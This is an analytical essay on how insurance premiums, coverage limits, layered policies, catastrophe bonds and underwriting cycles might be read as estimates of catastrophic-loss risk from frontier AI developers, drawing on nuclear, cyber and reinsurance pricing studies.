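Crude measures have the advantage of depending very little on the developer's opinion. An insurer might set prices from training compute, revenue and number of users, as Weil expects underwriters to do in part. Someone would have to guess how catastrophe risk rises with compute, and might guess badly. But the errors would be mostly the insurer's own, and a poor independent estimate can add more to the developer's estimate than a good one copied from the system card.

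The second reply is that insurers can act on what they know without putting all of it into the price, by refusing to cover a company until it meets their conditions. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Basic conditions could matter for AI too, since a 2025 IBM study cited by Schwarcz and Wolff found that 97 per cent of companies reporting a breach of an AI system lacked proper access controls for it.

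Conditions may make developers safer, but they make premiums less informative. Once every developer has met the same conditions, their premiums will tend to converge, and an outsider will learn more from which developer objected to a condition than from the prices. Requiring access to a developer's models would improve the estimate most. An insurer could refuse to quote until it had tested the developer's unreleased models itself, and could insist on repeating the tests before each major release. Schwarcz and Wolff's warning applies here too, because cyber insurers have often struggled to check that clients kept up the controls they had promised.

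The third reply is that an insurer could spend more on examining a frontier developer. Nobody would spend $50,000 examining the clinic-software company that pays a premium of $14,000. But if a developer paid $8 million for $100 million of cover, the insurer could spend $1 million a year on testing and use only an eighth of the premium. It would also have more time for each client. An underwriter told Baker and Griffith that D&O underwriters may look at two dozen companies or more in a month, whereas an insurer of frontier developers might have half a dozen clients altogether. Trout thinks his single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, would be the most likely to do this work.

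However, a specialised insurer would not have to investigate closely. If its clients had no other insurer to turn to, like those of the nuclear pools, it could charge more for the uncertainty instead. Competition can also discourage scrutiny. An underwriter in Baker and Griffith's study found that when cover was cheap and plentiful, clients could turn last to whichever insurer asked the hardest questions.

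### Half a dozen unusual clients

Frontier developers look more like large buyers of directors and officers (D&O) insurance than like buyers of cyber insurance. There are few of them, and each would pay a large enough premium to justify meeting its managers and asking for confidential information. The nuclear insurance pools had an even closer relationship with their clients, since their inspectors could visit every plant. So a specialised insurer probably wouldn't charge developers flat prices, as cyber insurers do, although flat prices may be a good forecast for the thousands of ordinary businesses that use AI.

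An insurer that gains access to a developer still has to interpret what it finds. A D&O underwriter who learns that a company has exaggerated its sales knows roughly what follows, because shareholders have sued over it many times. An AI underwriter who sees a worrying test result has no record of what such results have led to. The developer's own researchers have no such record either, but they have thought about the results for longer, and the underwriter would be tempted to accept their interpretation. This problem is worse for frontier AI than for cyber insurance, where underwriters have many past attacks to study.

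An underwriter would find it easier to judge a developer's managers than its technology. Baker and Griffith describe underwriters worrying about a company that promised 20 per cent growth without knowing how to achieve it, because someone under pressure would eventually be tempted to fake the numbers. A developer that has promised investors a release date puts similar pressure on its safety team. An insurer can ask who has the authority to delay a release, how often anyone has used it, and what happened to the last employee who raised a concern. It can judge the answers without understanding the inside of a neural network. A developer's risk report is also least likely to be frank about its management, so the insurer's opinion might be quite independent.

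If insurers priced those answers as D&O underwriters do, the effect on premiums would be visible but modest. Core's result implies that a developer one standard deviation worse than average would pay about 1.7 times as much as one a standard deviation better than average. That difference might be enough to tell a careful developer from a careless one, if the insurer and the policy wording were the same. It would be of little use in estimating the chance that a well-run developer had unknowingly built something dangerous.

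Nobody has measured how closely an AI insurer's errors would correlate with a developer's. The correlation is probably above 0.9 if the insurer reads system cards and application forms and then adds a margin. It is probably lower if the insurer has its own testers, has access to unreleased models without their safeguards, and routinely asks about details that are easy to overlook.

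## How much catastrophic loss would insurers agree to cover?

Even an insurer that knew everything it wanted to know about a frontier developer would limit how much cover it sold. Trout expects insurers to charge 6 to 10 per cent of the limit for the first few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, and he expects nobody to sell cover much beyond $500 million. Insurers, like most sellers, raise prices when demand is strong, but they also restrict the amount of catastrophe cover they sell, which they call their capacity. Beyond that amount, there is no premium from which to estimate a probability.

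### A thousand policies

The restriction comes from how losses occur. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a $1 million limit, to businesses that use AI (these figures are invented). Each business has a 1 per cent chance a year of claiming the full limit, so the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year.

If the businesses' accidents are independent, the number of claims will usually be close to ten. The standard deviation is about three claims (√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99)), and the chance of more than 19 claims is below 1 in 200.

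Now suppose that all 1,000 businesses run on the same AI model, and the only danger is a fault in that model. The fault has a 1 per cent chance of appearing in any year, and would make every business claim at once. The insurer would still pay $10 million a year on average, but it would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other one.

The table assumes that premiums cover the expected claims and shows what the insurer needs to survive all but the worst year in 200, the standard in European insurance law.

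| | Unrelated accidents | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims in a year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Claims to prepare for | $19 million | $1 billion |
| Capital needed beyond premiums | $9 million | $990 million |
| Capital per policy | $9,000 | $990,000 |

The chance of a claim on any one policy is the same in both columns, but the linked policies need 110 times as much capital. If shareholders want 8 per cent a year on that capital, each unrelated policy has to earn them $720 and each linked policy $79,200. Adding the $10,000 of expected claims, the insurer needs to charge about $10,700 for an unrelated policy and $89,200 for a linked one. The linked premium is about 9 per cent of the limit, which is within Trout's range for frontier developers, although the chance of a claim is only 1 per cent.

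The insurance industry depends on losses being mostly unrelated. Trout estimates that American property and casualty insurers, which cover damage and liability, had promised a total of $30 trillion to $45 trillion in coverage. Their capital at the time was about $1.1 trillion.

### Why insurers don't just charge more

A higher premium rewards shareholders for taking the risk, but adds little to the money available on the day of the loss. The 1,000 linked policies would bring in about $89 million a year, so the insurer would need more than eleven years without a claim to save up $1 billion. Wood likewise pointed out that premiums based on the expected loss from a reactor build up a fund very slowly, and that the accident might happen early.

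A large insurer can easily take a small share of such a risk. Suppose storms, fires and lawsuits give its yearly results a standard deviation of $1 billion. A $50 million policy against an AI catastrophe that has a 1 per cent chance of happening has a standard deviation of about $5 million. The standard deviations of unrelated risks combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the policy would raise the insurer's total by only about $12,000. A $5 billion policy is a hundred times larger but would raise the total by $117 million, more than 9,000 times as much. It is therefore much cheaper for a hundred insurers to take $50 million each than for one to take the whole $5 billion.

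That calculation assumes the AI catastrophe is unrelated to the insurer's other losses, and this may be wrong. A fault that ruins a developer could also lead to claims from thousands of its customers, and the same insurer may cover those customers under policies that don't mention AI.

Raising the price can also drive away safer clients. Suppose two developers look alike to an insurer, but one has a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of using up a $100 million limit and the other has a 5 per cent chance. Each knows its own risk and will pay up to twice its expected loss. If the insurer charges $2.75 million, the average expected loss, the safer developer won't buy, because it will pay at most $1 million. The insurer then covers only the riskier developer, whose expected loss is $5 million. It could charge that developer more than $5 million, but if it doesn't know how risky its worst client might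 be, it can't be sure any price is high enough. Reinsurers interviewed by Kunreuther and colleagues similarly said they would tend to refuse a client they suspected of hiding something. A law requiring both developers to buy insurance would keep the safer one in the market.

### The worst loss an insurer plans for

Insurers budget their capacity using the probable maximum loss, which is the most that a single event would cost them at a chosen level of rarity, such as once in 250 years. To estimate it for hurricanes, they simulate thousands of storms passing over a map of the buildings they insure and rank the resulting losses.

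Insurers often can't see which of their clients depend on which AI model, and this limits how much coverage they can sell. An insurer willing to lose $1 billion in one event can sell only 1,000 policies of $1 million each if a single fault might hit all of them. If it were sure that no fault could hit more than a tenth of its clients, it could sell 10,000, even if its estimate of how likely a fault is stayed the same.

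Capital based on the worst year in 200 also ignores losses rarer than that. If the shared fault had a 1-in-1,000 chance instead of 1 in 100, the worst year in 200 would have no claims, and the insurer would need no capital under the table's calculation. For such rare events a careful insurer needs another ceiling, and the simplest is the sum of all its policy limits. If it covers a single frontier developer, the most it can lose is the limit of that policy.

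Regulators and rating agencies also give insurers reasons to limit how much catastrophic loss they cover. Trout notes that regulators intervene more as an insurer's capital falls below set thresholds, and eventually take control of the company. Agencies such as AM Best grade insurers on their financial strength, and Trout's proposed mandate would accept only insurers graded A or better. An insurer that needs its grade to sell other kinds of policy may turn down a deal that looks profitable on average, because one bad year could lead to a downgrade.

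Reinsurance lets insurers share a large loss with companies around the world, but it doesn't make linked losses independent. Many insurers rely on the same reinsurers, which also have to add up their exposure to a single AI model.

### The money behind the industry

Kevin Kalinich of Aon, whose main worry is thousands of claims from one faulty model, told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. That is close to Trout's figure, but both figures are impressions from people in or near the trade, so their agreement is only modest support. Either amount is about ten times the largest limit that any specialist AI insurer sells today.

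The industry as a whole could pay far more. American property and casualty insurers had $1.30 trillion of capital in mid-2026 (Verisk, *U.S. P&C Insurers Post Strong Underwriting Gains Through First Half of 2026*, 2026), up slightly from the $1.27 trillion that state regulators reported for the end of 2025 (NAIC, *2025 Annual Property and Casualty and Title Insurance Industries Analysis Report*, 2026). Aon put the capital of the world's reinsurers at a record $800 billion, including $144.5 billion from outside investors through instruments such as catastrophe bonds (Jimenez-Sanchez, *Record $800bn reinsurance capital offers insurers growth opportunities heading into 1.1*, 2026). The broker Gallagher Re, which counts more narrowly, put the total at $648 billion for the end of 2025 (ProgramBusiness, *Reinsurance Capital Hits Record $648 Billion in 2025, Gallagher Re Reports*, 2026). The American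 and global totals overlap because Verisk's figure includes American reinsurers.

Compared with these sums, $500 million is tiny, at about 0.04 per cent of American insurers' capital. Verisk estimates from its models that natural catastrophes cause $171 billion of insured losses worldwide in an average year, or roughly $500 million a day. If a law required five developers to carry $2 billion of cover each, the low end of what Trout suggests, the total would be less than 1 per cent of American insurers' capital.

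But that capital belongs to separate companies, many of which sell mainly car or home insurance, and it already backs all their other policies. Each company decides for itself how much to risk on AI. Hindustan Times reports that insurers are racing to cover AI data centres, which Aon calls their "biggest ever opportunity". A data centre has a known location and rebuilding cost, so an insurer can work out the most it could lose. That limit is much harder to work out for the harm a model might cause to third parties.

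### Seventy years of nuclear capacity

The American nuclear pool, which a law pushes to offer as much cover as it can, now insures each reactor site for at most $500 million, according to American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance*. This limit applies to the whole lifetime of the policy, so claims from one accident reduce the cover left for the next.

The pool's first limit, in 1956, was $60 million, when no other American industry had ever been able to buy more than $15 million. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the nuclear regulator, puts that original limit at $546 million in 2019 dollars, compared with the $450 million on offer from 2017. The insurers' real capacity had therefore shrunk by 18 per cent over six decades with one serious accident. The pool's 23 members had more than $300 billion of capital between them and kept 66 per cent of the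 risk on each site, or about $297 million, which was roughly 0.1 per cent of that capital. They passed another 27 per cent to a mutual owned by the reactor operators, so some of the "private" capacity came from the industry being insured.

The nuclear pool charges far less than insurers would probably charge AI developers. NRC's *Nuclear Insurance* puts the average 2025 premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million, which is 0.22 per cent of a $500 million limit. Trout's 6 to 10 per cent for frontier AI is roughly 27 to 45 times higher. Yet cover for both reactors and AI seems to stop at around $500 million. If insurers set that ceiling mainly by how likely they thought a disaster was, they should be willing to sell much more cover for reactors than for AI.

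The matching ceilings could be a coincidence, and reactor owners have less need for additional private cover. They jointly pay for accident losses above $500 million, which brings the total available to more than $16 billion, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Outside insurers supply about 3 per cent of that total.

### What a refusal means

In 1981, Wood had to deal with missing prices. Denenberg's estimate of 1 in 1,700 applied only to accidents costing up to $95 million, because the pools sold no cover beyond that, and policymakers cared most about the worse accidents. Wood considered three ways to interpret the insurers' refusal to sell more.

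The price of the cover insurers do sell, for reactors or for AI, limits how likely they can think a larger loss is. If they sell the first $500 million of cover for 10 per cent of that limit a year, they must put the chance of losing all of it at no more than about 10 per cent a year. They can't put the chance of a $2 billion loss from the same causes any higher, because a loss has to pass $500 million to reach $2 billion. A ceiling of 10 per cent a year is not reassuring, but it is far from certainty. Insurers' refusal to sell more cover therefore shouldn't be treated as an infinite price, as if they were certain that a worse accident would happen. Even an insurer certain of paying out $100 million would want a premium of only about $100 million plus expenses.

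Wood next suggested that insurers might think the worst accidents very unlikely and still be unable to afford to cover them. For example, an insurer might sell $2 billion of cover against an event with a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. If it collects $8 million a year after expenses, four times the expected loss, it makes a good profit on average but needs 250 years to save enough to pay a full claim.

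The pool's history fits this reading fairly well. After Three Mile Island the pool raised its limit from $140 million to $160 million, whereas a limit based on fear of accidents should have fallen. The increase may only have been catching up with inflation, since in 2019 dollars the new limit was worth $563 million and the old one had been worth $591 million in 1977. Arceneaux and colleagues report that several insurers left the pool after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because they worried about terrorism at reactors, and that another left after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Despite the departures after 2001, the pool raised its limit to $300 million in 2003.

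Kalinich's remark also fits, because it is about linked claims, not how likely a failure is. But insurers might charge Trout's high prices because they think an AI catastrophe is quite likely. Wood's suggestion assumes that insurers have an estimate but can't act on it. With AI, many may have no estimate, and an underwriter who doesn't know the odds would refuse cover, as would one who thinks they are low but can't raise the capital.

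Finally, Wood considered whether existing institutions simply didn't allow such cover, but he was sceptical because insurers had had decades to invent new arrangements for reactors and had shown no interest. The explanation is stronger for AI, where the specialist market is only a few years old and no pool exists. When the nuclear pool began, it quadrupled the largest limit available to any American industry, and the Price-Anderson Act gave insurers and reactor owners a reason to keep it going. Trout thinks lawmakers could get a similar result by encouraging developers to form a mutual and threatening to make insurers create a joint pool if they don't. But a pool's limit is only the sum of what its members will risk. If insurers with $300 billion of capital risked the same 0.1 per cent of it on a frontier developer, they would offer about $300 million, plus whatever reinsurers agreed to add.

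Because insurers make their living by taking on risk, a refusal may itself be a warning, but its strength depends on how often they refuse things that turn out to be safe. Trout says they typically leave the market when a catastrophic risk is new. Suppose an observer thinks a new technology has a 10 per cent chance of being very dangerous. If insurers refuse $2 billion of cover for 95 per cent of very dangerous new technologies and 90 per cent of the rest, a refusal should raise that estimate only to 10.5 per cent. In the late 1990s, Trout notes, insurers widely excluded losses from the "millennium bug", the fault that might have made computers misread the year 2000. The date passed with little damage, although insurers had also pressed their clients to fix the problem.

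An insurer's refusal to cover one particular developer would be much more informative. Suppose one developer in five is careless, and an insurer that has examined them all rejects half of the careless ones and one in twenty of the careful ones. A refusal then raises the probability that a developer is careless from 20 to 71 per cent. But outsiders might never hear about the refusal, because neither the insurer nor the developer has much reason to publish a rejected application.

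## What do the prices of the highest layers show about the worst losses?

Insurers usually split a large amount of cover into layers, so a frontier developer that bought $500 million of cover would probably have several stacked policies. Each starts paying when the loss passes its attachment point and stops once it has paid its limit. Ordinary lawsuits would use up part of the bottom layer and rarely reach the others. The insurer of the top layer pays only after a disaster, so its price should be the best guide to how insurers judge the risk of disaster.

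### What each layer pays

If a developer owes X in a year, a layer with attachment point a and limit l pays:

min(max(X − a, 0), l)

The layer pays the part of the loss above a, up to l. Its expected loss is the mean of that payment over everything that might happen in the year.

A hypothetical insurance tower has three layers. The first covers losses up to $100 million, the second covers the next $150 million and the third covers the next $250 million. A $300 million loss would use up the first two layers and cost the third insurer $50 million.

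Suppose the insurers see a 1 per cent chance of a $200 million loss and a 0.5 per cent chance of a $1 billion loss. The second layer would pay $100 million in one case and its full $150 million in the other, so its expected loss is:

$100,000,000 × 0.01 + $150,000,000 × 0.005 = $1,750,000

The table does the same for all three layers, using the earlier example's assumptions that expenses take 30 per cent of each premium and that the rest is four times the expected loss.

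| Layer | Expected loss | Premium | Rate on line (premium ÷ limit) | Expected loss ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $100 million | $1.5 million | $8.6 million | 8.6% | 1.5% |
| $100–250 million | $1.75 million | $10 million | 6.7% | 1.17% |
| $250–500 million | $1.25 million | $7.1 million | 2.9% | 0.5% |

If those guesses about loading are right, an outsider who sees only the premiums can calculate the last column by multiplying each rate on line by 0.7 and dividing by 4. The result is the chance of a loss passing each point in the layer, averaged over the layer. A loss can't be more likely to pass a high point than a low one, so the chance of passing the top of a layer is at most this average, and the chance of passing the bottom is at least this average.

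The three prices therefore imply that the chance of a loss above $100 million is between 1.17 and 1.5 per cent, and that the chance of one above $250 million is between 0.5 and 1.17 per cent. These ranges include the insurers' own estimates in the example, which were 1.5 and 0.5 per cent. If the insurers decided that the $1 billion loss was ten times as likely, the price of the top layer would rise tenfold, whereas making a catastrophe ten times as likely raised the premium for the $50 million policy described earlier by only 22 per cent.

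### Losses above the last layer

The table would be the same if the insurers feared a $100 billion loss instead of the $1 billion one, because the top layer would pay $250 million either way. Any layer that ends at $500 million has the same price whether there is a 1 per cent chance of a $1 billion loss or of a $100 billion loss, even though the expected harm is $10 million a year in the first case and $1 billion in the second.

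The top price still implies that the chance of a loss above $500 million is at most 0.5 per cent a year, but it doesn't show how quickly the chance falls as losses get larger. If Trout is right that nobody would sell much more than $500 million of cover, premiums for frontier AI would leave out most of the losses people would call catastrophic.

### A loss curve for reactors

Some economists have tried to estimate the chance of losses larger than any insurer covers. They choose a formula for how the chance of a loss falls as its size grows, adjust it until it reproduces the premiums, and then extend it to those larger losses.

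Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, did this for American reactors to estimate how much the legal cap on liability was worth to operators. They assumed a log-logistic curve, on which, for large losses, each tenfold increase in size divides the chance by about the same number. Two facts are enough to determine such a curve, and they used the premiums for the first $160 million of cover and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimate of the probability of a worst-case accident. They concluded that the cap was worth $60 million per reactor-year when it was $560 million, and $22 million after Congress raised it to $7 billion in 1988.

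In a comment on the paper, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, argued that these figures were four to ten times too high because Dubin and Rothwell had misread the policy. They had assumed that it paid only for accidents costing between $1 million and $160 million in total. In fact it paid the first $160 million of any accident, however large. The corrected condition is:

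average payout on accidents up to $160 million + $160 million × chance of a larger accident = $280,000

Dubin and Rothwell left out the second term, so they had to attribute the whole premium to smaller accidents. With the correction, the cap was worth about $13.3 million per reactor-year before 1988 and $2.3 million after, according to *Capping Environmental Liability*, a later paper by Heyes and Liston-Heyes.

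The other condition came from the regulator, which put the chance of an accident costing more than $10 billion at 8 in 10 million a year. An official estimate therefore fixed the far end of the curve, although premiums are supposed to be a check on such estimates.

Heyes and Liston-Heyes's Canadian figures show how much depends on that choice. In 1995 Ontario Hydro, the province's electricity company, paid C$125,000 a year to insure a reactor at Darlington for C$75 million, the most it could owe under Canadian law. Heyes and Liston-Heyes took off 30 per cent for overheads and profit, which left C$87,500 for claims. Experts' estimates of the chance of the severest accident ran from under 1 in a million a year to more than 1 in 100,000, and plausible damage ran from $1 billion to $100 billion. Heyes and Liston-Heyes fitted a curve to each of ten combinations of probability and damage. From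 the same premium, they got expected damage of between C$0.56 million and C$146 million a year, a 260-fold range.

The highest figures look wrong even on their own assumptions. An insurer that expects to pay C$87,500 a year can't put the chance of losing the full C$75 million above about 1 in 860. Even if every accident that bad cost C$100 billion, the expected damage would be only C$117 million a year, and in the scenario the chance of a C$100 billion accident is at most 1 in 100,000. The fitting method may explain the error. Heyes and Liston-Heyes, following Dubin and Rothwell, divided each fitted value by its target, multiplied the two ratios together and looked for a result close to one. A curve that gave twice the right premium and half the right accident probability would produce a result of exactly one.

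Heyes later wrote in the magazine Regulation (2002) that both sets of estimates were unreliable at best and that the truth could well be ten times his own figure. The method assumes that someone at the insurance company knows the real odds and prices accordingly, so that an outsider can work out the odds from the price. Heyes thinks no such person exists, and calls the situation "symmetric ignorance". He also quotes Rothwell as saying that the results depend crucially on assumptions. In the mid-1990s, before the correction appeared, an economist testifying in a Canadian court had made no estimate for Canada and referred to Dubin and Rothwell's $22 million for the United States.

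Heyes's objection applies at least as strongly to frontier AI. A premium can still reflect an insurer's judgment when nobody knows the odds, and that judgment may be useful. But someone who extends a curve from that premium to a $100 billion loss is adding their own judgment to the insurer's.

### A loss curve for cyber attacks

The reactor studies had only one premium, whereas cyber insurers' filings contain thousands. In *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, Woods, Moore and Simpson (2021) used pricing schedules that 26 insurers had filed in California to calculate what each would charge a retailer with $50 million in annual revenue for every combination of limit and deductible (the part of a loss that the client pays). This gave them 6,828 prices for liability cover.

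For each insurer, Woods and colleagues' program tried a curve, calculated the expected payout under every combination, compared the results with the filed prices and adjusted the curve to reduce the error. Of the six families of curve they tested, the gamma distribution, which usually gave very large losses little weight, fitted 16 of the 26 insurers best, with an average error of 22 per cent across all of them. They then averaged the best curve for each insurer, as Francis Galton had averaged fairgoers' guesses of the size of an ox.

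The averaged curve gives the retailer a 2.3 per cent chance each year of a liability loss between $100,000 and $10 million. That estimate has reasonable support, because most of the insurers sold limits of $10 million or more. It is probably too high, because Woods and colleagues treated the whole premium as expected claims, with no allowance for loading.

They also give an expected loss of $428,000 a year, which is much less reliable. More than half of it comes from the possibility that this small retailer will lose between $1 billion and $10 billion. A single insurer accounts for 99.2 per cent of the curve's losses above $100 million. The paper names one insurer in its text and another in its tables, but neither sold a limit above $5 million. The insurer's prices could therefore contain no information about billion-dollar losses, and the curve that fitted them best happened to have a very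 long tail.

Woods and colleagues call any inference beyond the maximum limit "essentially extrapolation". They suggest that readers might leave that insurer out, or count every loss above $100 million as $100 million. Either choice would be reasonable, but the prices can't show which is better.

### Why a top layer's price may not be an estimate

Even below the limit, insurers often don't estimate the chance of a large loss separately for each client. In one schedule, which Woods and colleagues reproduce in part, a $2 million limit costs 1.132 times as much as a $1 million limit, and a $3 million limit 1.245 times as much. If the first million of cover costs the retailer $4,964, the second costs $655 and the third $561. Before allowance for loading, these prices imply chances of about 1 in 200, 1 in 1,530 and 1 in 1,780.

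The insurer made only one judgment about the retailer, the price of the first million, so the three figures amount to one estimate. The insurers' factors for higher limits generally did not vary with the client's industry or the type of cover. One schedule goes up to a $1 billion limit, which costs 56 times as much as the first million. The nuclear pools scaled their prices in the same way. If insurers did this with frontier developers, a company that faced many small lawsuits over its chatbot would pay more for its catastrophe layer, whatever its models were capable of.

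Woods and colleagues also found five filings that priced only excess layers, which sit above another policy. Most set the price as a percentage of the policy underneath, and the researchers left them out because they were hard to interpret. So their data on high losses come from insurers that sold a high limit in one policy, not from the top layers of towers.

Minimum prices, like the one that probably produced Denenberg's 1 in 1,700, can hide how likely an insurer thinks a loss is. An insurer that won't sell a top layer for less than 2 per cent of its limit will charge 2 per cent whether it puts the chance of a loss at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

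A high layer may also have few bidders. Suppose three reinsurers would accept minimum premiums of 3, 5 and 9 per cent of the limit. If all three bid, the first can win with a quote just under 5 per cent. If the first already carries too much AI risk and stays out, the second can charge almost 9 per cent. The price nearly doubles even though nobody's estimate of the risk has changed. An outsider would need to see the losing bids to know this, and insurers don't normally publish them.

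### Catastrophe bonds

Investors can also provide a top layer by buying a catastrophe bond. The company that wants cover sets up a separate legal entity, which holds the investors' money in safe assets. Each year the company pays them a coupon, which serves as the premium. Investors lose some or all of their money if a catastrophe defined in the contract happens, and otherwise get it back when the bond ends.

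A bond's price is in some ways easier to use than an insurer's. Hedge funds and specialist funds can bid for it, and holders can sell it to one another, so its price can change at any time instead of once a year. For hurricane bonds, a modelling firm also estimates the expected loss in advance. Investors can compare that estimate with the spread, which is what they earn above the interest on the safe assets.

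In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil, who want to create such bonds for AI, cite records from Artemis, which tracks this market. They write that the spread has historically been roughly two to five times the expected loss, with higher multiples for new or badly modelled risks. At those multiples, a 10 per cent spread would imply an expected loss of 2 to 5 per cent a year.

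Insurers have sold bonds against cyber catastrophes since 2023, when the London insurer Beazley placed the first. These sales show that investors will accept a risk with a short record. But a multiple is only as reliable as the expected loss used to calculate it, and for the largest cyber events that figure is itself a judgment. The reinsurer Gen Re points out in *Risk You Can Price, Uncertainty You Cannot* that the biggest AI and cyber events have not yet happened at scale, so there is no frequency to observe and no distribution to fit. Cyber bonds would also be an imprecise measure of AI risk, because their investors are pricing attacks of every kind.

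### A bond for AI catastrophes

Reti and Weil's bond would work like a hurricane bond, with a frontier developer paying the coupon. They assume an expected loss of 2 per cent of the investors' money each year and a risk multiple of four to six, and add the expected loss once more as a base rate:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10 to 14 per cent a year

The multiple on a catastrophe bond is usually the whole spread divided by the expected loss. By that definition, Reti and Weil's coupon is five to seven times the expected loss, which is at or above the top of the historical range. A multiple of four to six would give a coupon of 8 to 12 per cent.

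Reti and Weil chose the 2 per cent expected loss themselves and no investor has bid, so the overlap between their range and the 6 to 10 per cent that Trout expects insurers to charge doesn't show agreement about the risk. Dividing their coupon by their multiple would only recover their assumption. If a bond did sell at a 12 per cent spread, the historical multiples would imply an expected loss between 2.4 and 6 per cent. A multiple of eleven, like the one the median actuary applied to an ambiguous, correlated risk, would imply 1.1 per cent.

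The size of the market is an assumption too. Reti and Weil suppose that five developers would each pay about $10 million a year, which would support $350 million to $500 million of cover if premiums were 10 to 14 per cent of the cover. They call this a floor and think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

Investors would probably demand a higher spread on an AI catastrophe bond than on a hurricane bond with the same probability of loss. Hurricanes have little effect on the stock market, but an AI disaster large enough to trigger the bond would probably also lower the share prices of AI companies. According to an article in AI Frontiers, investors could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks. The cost of that protection would vary with the stock market, so the bond's spread could change even if the risk of an AI disaster did not.

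Under the proposal, each developer's coupon would also include a surcharge based on a Catastrophic Risk Index, a safety rating built from the work of evaluators such as METR. The surcharge would give developers a reason to earn better ratings, but differences between developers' coupons would then partly reflect the evaluators' opinion instead of the investors'. An outsider who wanted the investors' view would have to look at the prices at which investors later traded the bonds. If a developer's bond lost value while its rating stayed the same, investors presumably thought the rating too generous.

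The probability that the price refers to depends on the bond's trigger. If the bond pays after a court award, investors have to forecast litigation as well as accidents, as liability insurers do. If it pays once AI losses across the whole industry pass a set amount, we can learn little about any one developer from its price. A parametric trigger, which depends on a measurable event such as a model gaining unauthorised access to a set quantity of resources, comes closest to a direct bet on the danger. But the bond could then pay out after a harmless event that met the definition, or fail to pay after a disaster that didn't meet it.

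A parametric bond could also fill the gap in price information above $500 million. The bond can be much smaller than the damage that triggers it, so investors could put up $100 million and lose it only if an AI system caused, say, $50 billion of damage. The spread would then depend on the chance of a $50 billion disaster. A developer acting in its own interest would be unlikely to buy this protection, since a $50 billion bill could bankrupt it and the $100 million would go to its creditors.

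Reti and Weil add that if the bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, this would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors could also stay away because the trigger was badly worded or because they already owned too many AI shares. A bond that sold at a high spread would be better evidence, because at least some investors would have risked money at that price.

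## How much do premiums change when the risk has not?

In 1993, American insurers paid five to seven times the historical average price for protection against hurricanes, earthquakes and other natural disasters. That is the price per dollar of expected loss, so it already accounts for how much cover each insurer bought. An outsider who read the premiums as probabilities would have concluded that disasters had become several times as likely.

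The figure comes from *The Pricing of U.S. Catastrophe Reinsurance* (Froot and O'Connell, 1999). Insurance prices tend to rise and fall in this way, though rarely by so much. They move between hard markets, where cover is scarce and expensive, and soft markets, where it is cheap and easy to find. Cummins and Weiss, in *The Structure, Conduct, and Regulation of the Property-Liability Insurance Industry*, put the average length of this underwriting cycle at about six years. But estimates of its length are very uncertain, according to the handbook chapter *Insurance Price Volatility and Underwriting Cycles*, so nobody can correct a premium for the cycle just by counting the years since the last peak.

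### Why a hurricane can raise the price of earthquake cover

The best-known explanation is the capacity-constraint theory of the economists Ralph Winter and Anne Gron. Insurers need capital to back their policies, and a very bad year uses some of it up. They could sell new shares, but investors know less than managers about the claims still to come and may take the sale as a sign of trouble. Cummins and Danzon (1997) add another obstacle in *Price, Financial Quality, and Capital Flows in Insurance Markets*. Some of the new money makes the insurer's existing policies safer, but the holders of those policies pay nothing extra, so the new investors may lose out.

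After losses deplete their capital, insurers mostly wait for profits to rebuild it. Gron and Lucas, in *External Financing and Insurance Cycles*, found that the money insurers raised by issuing securities or cutting payouts to shareholders was small compared with what they had lost. While capital is low, insurers sell less cover, and buyers bid up the price. The same capital backs every policy, so the price can rise even for risks that caused no losses. Profits from the higher prices rebuild capital, and insurers then compete for clients until cover is cheap.

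The effect on a premium can be large. In the earlier example of a developer paying $8 million for $100 million of cover, $3 million went to the cost of capital. If scarcity doubled that cost and nothing else changed, the premium would be:

($1.4 million + $6 million + $1.2 million) ÷ 0.7 = $12.3 million

That is 54 per cent more, for the same estimate of the risk.

The capacity-constraint theory has done fairly well in tests. Gron (1994), in *Capacity Constraints and Cycles in Property-Casualty Insurance Markets*, found across four lines of insurance that unexpected falls in capacity led to higher prices and profits. Choi, Hardigree and Thistle (2002), in *The Property/Liability Insurance Cycle*, tested six theories of pricing on data from 1935 to 1997 and found that only the capacity-constraint theory and a simple actuarial model fitted.

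### What Hurricane Andrew did to everyone else's premiums

Insurers might also raise prices after a disaster because they have learned something about the risk. Hurricane Andrew cost them $20 billion in August 1992, and some were surprised by how badly houses in Homestead, Florida, stood up to the wind. Charging more for hurricane cover in Florida would then be a sensible response to a higher estimate of the risk.

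To separate the two explanations, Froot and O'Connell studied 489 reinsurance contracts that the broker Guy Carpenter had arranged for 37 American insurers between 1970 and 1994. They used the record of disasters since 1949 to simulate 1,250 years of catastrophes, worked out what each contract would have paid on average, and divided the premium by that amount. Then they compared insurers that were exposed to a disaster with insurers that were not. A reinsurer might learn something about Florida's roofs from Hurricane Andrew, but very little about earthquakes in California.

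After Hurricane Andrew, even insurers with no business in the south-east paid much more for reinsurance, and prices rose the most for the contracts least exposed to hurricanes. Over the whole period, a $10 billion disaster raised contract prices by an average of about 19 per cent in the following year. An insurer that held the entire market in the affected region would have paid only about 4 per cent more on top of that. When Froot and O'Connell measured exposure by type of disaster instead of by region, the general increase was over 40 per cent. Insurers also bought 5 to 16 per cent less cover, which suggests that supply had shrunk, since frightened buyers would normally want more.

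In some versions of the analysis, reinsurers had also raised their estimates of the risk, but this affected prices much less than scarce capital did. Froot and O'Connell conclude in a companion paper, *On the Pricing of Intermediated Risks*, that reinsurers' market power can't fully explain the high prices either, and that their high cost of capital seems to have played an important part.

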